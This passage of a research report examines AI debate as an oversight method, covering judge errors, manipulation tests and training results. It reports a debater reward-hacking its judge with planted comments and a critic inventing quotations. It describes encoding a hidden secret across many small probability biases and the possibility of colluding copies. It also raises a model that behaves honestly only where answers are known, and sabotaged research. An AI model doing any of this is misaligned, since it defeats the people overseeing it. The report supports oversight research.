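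Inference was the premise that failed most often, in 12 of the 24 cases. Framing (what the question means and which parts of it count) failed in eight, and a fact was missing in one. This order depends on the tasks, since half of the debates were exercises in pure logic, where little else can go wrong. On TruthfulQA, framing was the main problem.

Human judges made similar mistakes in the short-story debates. Michael and colleagues often gave more than one reason for a wrong verdict, so their percentages overlap. The judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the wrong verdicts, and the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition in 29%. The judge had misread the question in 17%, and the question itself was faulty in 13%. The most common reason, at 46%, was that the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. A judge who treats a debater's silence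 as a concession can easily go wrong in such cases.

Factual errors were the least common kind in both studies, partly because the short-story debates had certified quotations and the logic task supplied its facts in the question. In the experiment with fictional continents, where the facts came from an unreliable fact-checker, they became the main source of new errors for the larger judge. A debate about a company's accounts or a clinical trial would have no software to certify the evidence, so factual errors would probably be much more common.

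Better debaters could fix some of these failures by finding the evidence that the honest side missed. They would help less on the logic task, where the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument when the judge ruled the wrong way. For such problems, developers could use a program that checks logic for the last step.

A program can't decide what an ambiguous question means, because that depends on why somebody asked it. In the short-story debates, judges could settle such doubts by asking which answer the question's author had in mind, but a person who puts a new question to an AI system has no answer key. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters might ask the judge what the question means before committing to an answer. They also warn that a debater could use that conversation to talk the judge into a reading that favors its own side.

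## How debates are tested for manipulation

A test for manipulation needs a debater that has both a reason to mislead the judge and the ability to do it. If the dishonest debaters in an experiment are clumsy, the judge will do well, and developers won't find out what a skilled one could do. For this reason, they can't learn much about manipulation from a judge's average accuracy.

### Telling a debater to lie

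In the simplest test, researchers assign one debater the wrong answer and count how often it wins. Most of the experiments on judges' accuracy worked this way. The test is easy to run, but the debater is lying because it was told to and may not lie well, as probably happened in the debates about fictional continents. A model with its own reason to deceive might try harder, or argue honestly until an important question came up.

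Experimenters also need a baseline. If judges do better with a debate than alone, the improvement may come only from facts that the debaters could see and the judges couldn't. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge for one answer, but this is a weak comparison because half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to using the judge's accuracy as a measure at all. A judge that believes whatever a single AI system tells it will usually be right, because current models usually tell the truth. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would score over 90% while having no protection against a model that lied.

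The "agent score difference" is a proposed measure of how much an AI system gains by being honest. The experimenter runs each question twice, with the system arguing once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, and compares how strongly the judge believes it each time. If the judge gives the right answer a probability of 80% when the system argues for it, and the wrong answer 60% when the system argues for that, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. If a trusting judge believes the system completely both times, the difference is zero, and training with that judge would give the system no reason to be honest.

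Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a slightly different scoring formula, under which the largest possible difference is 2.

| What the judge had to go on | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Its own opinion | 1.24 |
| One argument from one AI system | 1.23 |
| Consultancy in which it could ask questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

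Debate did best, but only slightly better than the judge's own opinion, and the experiment was small. In consultancy, when the judge could question the lone consultant, lying worked almost as well as honesty. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the conversation made this judge easier to manipulate. If they are right, a judge who wants to question a debater should let the opponent respond.

An average difference can also obscure a few questions on which lying works well, and a model could learn to lie on just those. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future tests examine the worst cases. They also acknowledge that their method works only because current models will argue honestly or dishonestly when told to.

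### Training debaters to win

Training the debaters is a harder test of the judge than instructing one to lie, because training can expose weaknesses that nobody thought to put in the instructions. Experimenters train the debaters against a fixed judge and compare the judge's approval with the debaters' accuracy. If approval rises while accuracy falls, the debaters have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

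*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) is an early study of debate training. It used a small Llama 3 model and questions about short stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, couldn't read. At first the judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were right, so the researchers retrained it on human verdicts before they began.

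Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Consultancy training made the consultants more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The debaters learned to quote nearly twice as much of the story, while the consultants mostly repeated themselves.

Arnesen and colleagues added two comparisons to find out why debate did better. Judges were right 68% of the time with a single consultant and 72% when the researchers averaged the verdicts from two separate consultancies, one for each answer. Accuracy rose to 75% when the judge read both consultants' arguments together, and to 77% with a debate. Most of the benefit came from seeing the case for both answers, since the debaters' replies to each other can account for only about two points.

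Arnesen and colleagues also had the arguments judged by GPT-4o, which had taken no part in the training. The two judges agreed almost perfectly on which versions of the debater were more persuasive (a correlation of 0.98), but much less on the consultants (0.51). This suggests that the consultants had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge. Adding a second judge is an easy way to detect such tricks, but it would miss a weakness that both judges share, such as a bias toward long answers.

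### What happened with and without an opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues ran this kind of test with much more capable models. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts provide the reward. They trained debater A on competition-style mathematics problems in three setups: alone in front of the judge, in front of the judge with debater B criticising each solution, and with rewards taken directly from an answer key. The third setup shows roughly how well A could do if the judge made no mistakes.

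All three began with the same model, which was about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. A started slightly below that level and soon passed it. When the judge provided the rewards, the researchers used the answer key only for measurement.

| How A trained | Highest accuracy on new problems |
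|---|---|
| Alone with the judge | 72.6% |
| Debate with B | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training alone and training with the answer key. That gain is only two percentage points, and it comes from just three runs without B and four with it. The more important result is that A's accuracy stayed close to its peak when training continued with B, whereas without B it fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

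When A trained without an opponent, it learned to add comments to its solutions that imitated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge checked less and less, and its written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. A did not learn to add such comments when it trained with B, though it still took shortcuts.

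B's behavior also changed during training. In most runs it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early on it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, whatever its instructions, because it received more reward when A lost. Some of its objections identified real gaps in A's reasoning, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. The judge could therefore learn very little from the mere fact that B objected, and had to examine what B said.

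The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. B began to bluff, inventing quotations and accusing A of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting A reply raised A's accuracy a great deal, to nearly the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply, but A's replies also relied on emphasis and accusations.

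In another test, the researchers instructed A to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and A ended up about as accurate as before, apparently because solving the problems was an easier way to win. The result is encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild and have not yet tried it on models that learned to deceive during earlier training.

Several other ideas failed. Requiring A to set out its solution in short numbered steps should have made checking easier, but it lowered A's peak accuracy and worsened reward hacking. Early runs that allowed a draw did no better than training A alone, and sometimes did worse. Kenton and colleagues mention this only briefly, but it gives reason to doubt that leaving debates undecided prevents manipulation. Using an opponent that did not train alongside A did not help either.

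Even the successful runs depended on the word limit that stopped B from winning by length. Kenton and colleagues conclude that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The limit worked in this experiment, but it can stop B from explaining a subtle mistake, and it addresses only a weakness the researchers had noticed. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, on easier problems, made the solutions more accurate but also taught the critic to win with false objections.

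Honest critics also had trouble convincing the judge. B learned to judge A's solutions reasonably well when the researchers used the answer key to reward it for correct judgments, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

### Which results a debater may cite

The judge in this study had an explicit rule about which premises to accept. A could use standard definitions and well-known facts from undergraduate mathematics without proving them. If A relied on a more advanced result, such as a theorem from a research paper, it had to include a complete proof. Otherwise, the judge was to treat the solution as incorrect. The judge decided which results counted as advanced.

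Fermat's little theorem, for example, states that if p is prime and a is a whole number, then a^p − a is divisible by p. Mathematics undergraduates learn to prove it, so A could cite it without proving it. A could not do the same with Fermat's Last Theorem, because Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s is more than a hundred pages long.

The rule puts the burden of proof in a sensible place when the judge can't look anything up. The instructions warn that A might cite results that don't exist, and a judge is much more likely to recognise an invented textbook fact than an invented research result. But the rule also excludes some good solutions. The judge's main task is to decide whether A's final answer is correct, yet the judge has to reject a solution that relies on a real but advanced theorem, even though its answer may well match the answer key.

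The rule also did not stop the judge from accepting unsupported claims. When A trained alone under the same rule, it still learned to exploit the judge. In one problem, nine letters arrive on a secretary's desk in numerical order during the day. Each goes on top of the pile, and the secretary always types the top letter next. At lunchtime, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

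Any of the first seven letters might still be in the pile, which gives 128 possible combinations. A assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, so it counted one order for each combination and answered 128. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive partway through the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, which add up to 704 over all the combinations. The judge repeated A's assumption and approved the answer.

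The rule about citations didn't apply here because A hadn't cited a theorem. The false premise was part of how A described the problem. An opponent can help by drawing attention to such a premise. In a problem from the debate runs, A's answer required a certain equation to have three positive solutions. B pointed out, within its 100-word limit, that the equation had only one in this case, and the judge ruled against A.

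### When the verdict is right and the judge is still misled

These tests count a debate as a success if the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can win honestly and still influence what the judge believes about other things. A true answer usually has many true arguments for it, and the debater chooses which ones to present, in what order and with what framing.

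Suppose A is defending the true total of the ledger and also wants the company to drop one of its suppliers. That supplier and another were each late with ten deliveries. A supports its total with six invoices, all from late deliveries by the supplier it wants dropped. Every invoice is genuine and the total is correct, so A wins. The judge may also conclude that this supplier is less reliable than the other. B has no reason to mention the other supplier's late deliveries, because they don't affect the total.

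Holland and colleagues describe this as a problem with two objectives. The debater pursues a hidden aim but must keep its chance of winning above some level. In their main example, the aim is to reveal information about something the judge didn't ask about. They measure this information in bits.

They apply this to doubly-efficient debate, where debater A states a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small errors. In the most stable case, an estimate passes if it is within about 0.17 percentage points of the truth. Suppose a debate includes a million questions on which people are evenly split. Debater A could report 50.1% every time if a secret fact is true, and 49.9% if it is false. All of these estimates would pass, and the chance of a final yes would change by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

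Anyone who saw the estimates and knew the code could read the secret immediately. Someone who saw only the results of the random draws could still guess it correctly about 98% of the time, because the draws would produce about 501,000 yeses in one case and 499,000 in the other, and chance usually shifts such a count by only about 500. Holland and colleagues show that the information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when each round reveals very little.

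Holland and colleagues offer a proof of concept about hidden messages, but they don't show that a human judge would change their mind. They count information as revealed whether or not the judge notices it. Another copy of the model might notice it, though, which would matter if the two copies were colluding.

One proposed partial remedy is for B to also look for small errors that persist over many rounds. This would expose the code, because a bias that goes unnoticed on any single question shows up in the average. It would give the judge more work, and it wouldn't catch the debater who chose the six invoices, because everything that debater said was accurate. To test for that kind of influence, experimenters could give a debater a hidden aim and ask the judge about unrelated matters before and after the debate.

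### How well AI systems persuade people

AI systems can already change people's opinions more effectively than skilled human persuaders can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again.

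The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and could win cash prizes. They raised people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems raised them by 4.6 points more. Many of the debaters then returned and practised against the AI system that had beaten them, but still trailed it by about four points.

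The AI systems lost their whole advantage when the researchers limited them to human speed and length, about 50 words per message and a minute and a half to write each one. Without the limits, they averaged 294 words per message, replied almost instantly, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far people's opinions moved.

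Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. In a debate, an opponent therefore has to point out false claims, because people can't be relied on to notice them.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The effects on opinions mostly faded within five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI systems. This fading would do little to protect a debate, because the judge decides within minutes.

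These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, because nobody argued for the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore didn't measure how much protection an opponent would give. Their results support using word limits, though a limit also leaves an honest debater less room to correct a false claim.

### What a clean record proves

The test found no manipulation in the 39 debates where the larger judge could check twenty claims. A liar who wins each debate with probability r loses all 39 with probability (1 − r)^39, which is 5% when r is about 7.4%. This result is therefore compatible with a liar who would win more than 700 of the next 10,000 debates.

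Dividing 3 by the number of debates gives a quick estimate of this limit. To show with the same confidence that a liar wins less than 1% of the time, an experimenter needs 299 debates without a failure. Showing that a liar wins less than 0.1% of the time requires 2,995.

The calculation assumes that the debates are independent. If an experimenter repeats 13 questions three times each, and all three repetitions of each question give the same result, there are only 13 independent trials. The upper limit then rises from about 7% to about 21%.

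Relying on the test also assumes that future debates will resemble the tested ones, but training can make them different. A debater that has learned which ledger entries the judge misreads, such as the bracketed refunds, can steer every debate to one of them.

### Tests need answers that somebody already trusts

Experimenters have to know which debater is lying to count how often the liar wins. Kenton and colleagues had reference answers to their mathematics problems, and the experiments with short stories relied on the people who wrote the questions for the correct answers. But developers mainly want to use debate on questions without trusted answers, so they have to assume that the results carry over to those questions.

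The answer key is itself a premise accepted on trust. If 20 of the 1,000 answers in a key are wrong, the "honest" debater defends a false answer in those 20 debates and the "liar" defends the true one. A judge who always found the truth would score 98%, while a judge who made the same 20 mistakes as the key would score 100%. Developers could use debate to check the key, but they would first need to know that those debates were free of manipulation. Eventually they have to rely on answers they trust for other reasons, such as those with computer-verified proofs.

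An answer key may also cover only part of what matters. Kenton and colleagues measured whether A's final answer was right, so a correct answer with faulty reasoning counted as a success. Opinions on public policy have no answer key, so the persuasion experiments could measure how far people's opinions moved but not whether they should have moved.

When there is no answer key, experimenters can plant the errors themselves. The research note *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of real AI safety research and secretly sabotaged versions of it. People do poorly at telling the two versions apart, a task close to the use that UK AISI has in mind for debate. Debate gave an AI judge little or no advantage over working alone.

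Another method looked more promising. It used many AI agents, each searching for one specific kind of sabotage. Researchers score this task by how often a judge finds a randomly chosen sabotaged project more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The agents improved the score by about 0.09, but Yudelson and colleagues say this could be due to chance. Their work is still in progress, so it is too early to conclude that debate can't help. Even a good result would apply only to the kinds of sabotage the benchmark's designers thought of.

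When Kenton and colleagues trained A on only a fifth of the problems, its ability to please the judge transferred to new problems better than its ability to solve them, which isn't reassuring. They suggest a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. An author of UK AISI's safety case sketch, commenting online as marie db, was "pretty unsure" whether debaters would converge on honesty or on subtle manipulation.

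A capable model might also recognise which questions have known answers. It could then argue honestly about competition mathematics, where researchers can catch it lying, but manipulate the judge on questions without known answers, such as those about a company's research plans. Tests that rely on known answers would not detect this manipulation.
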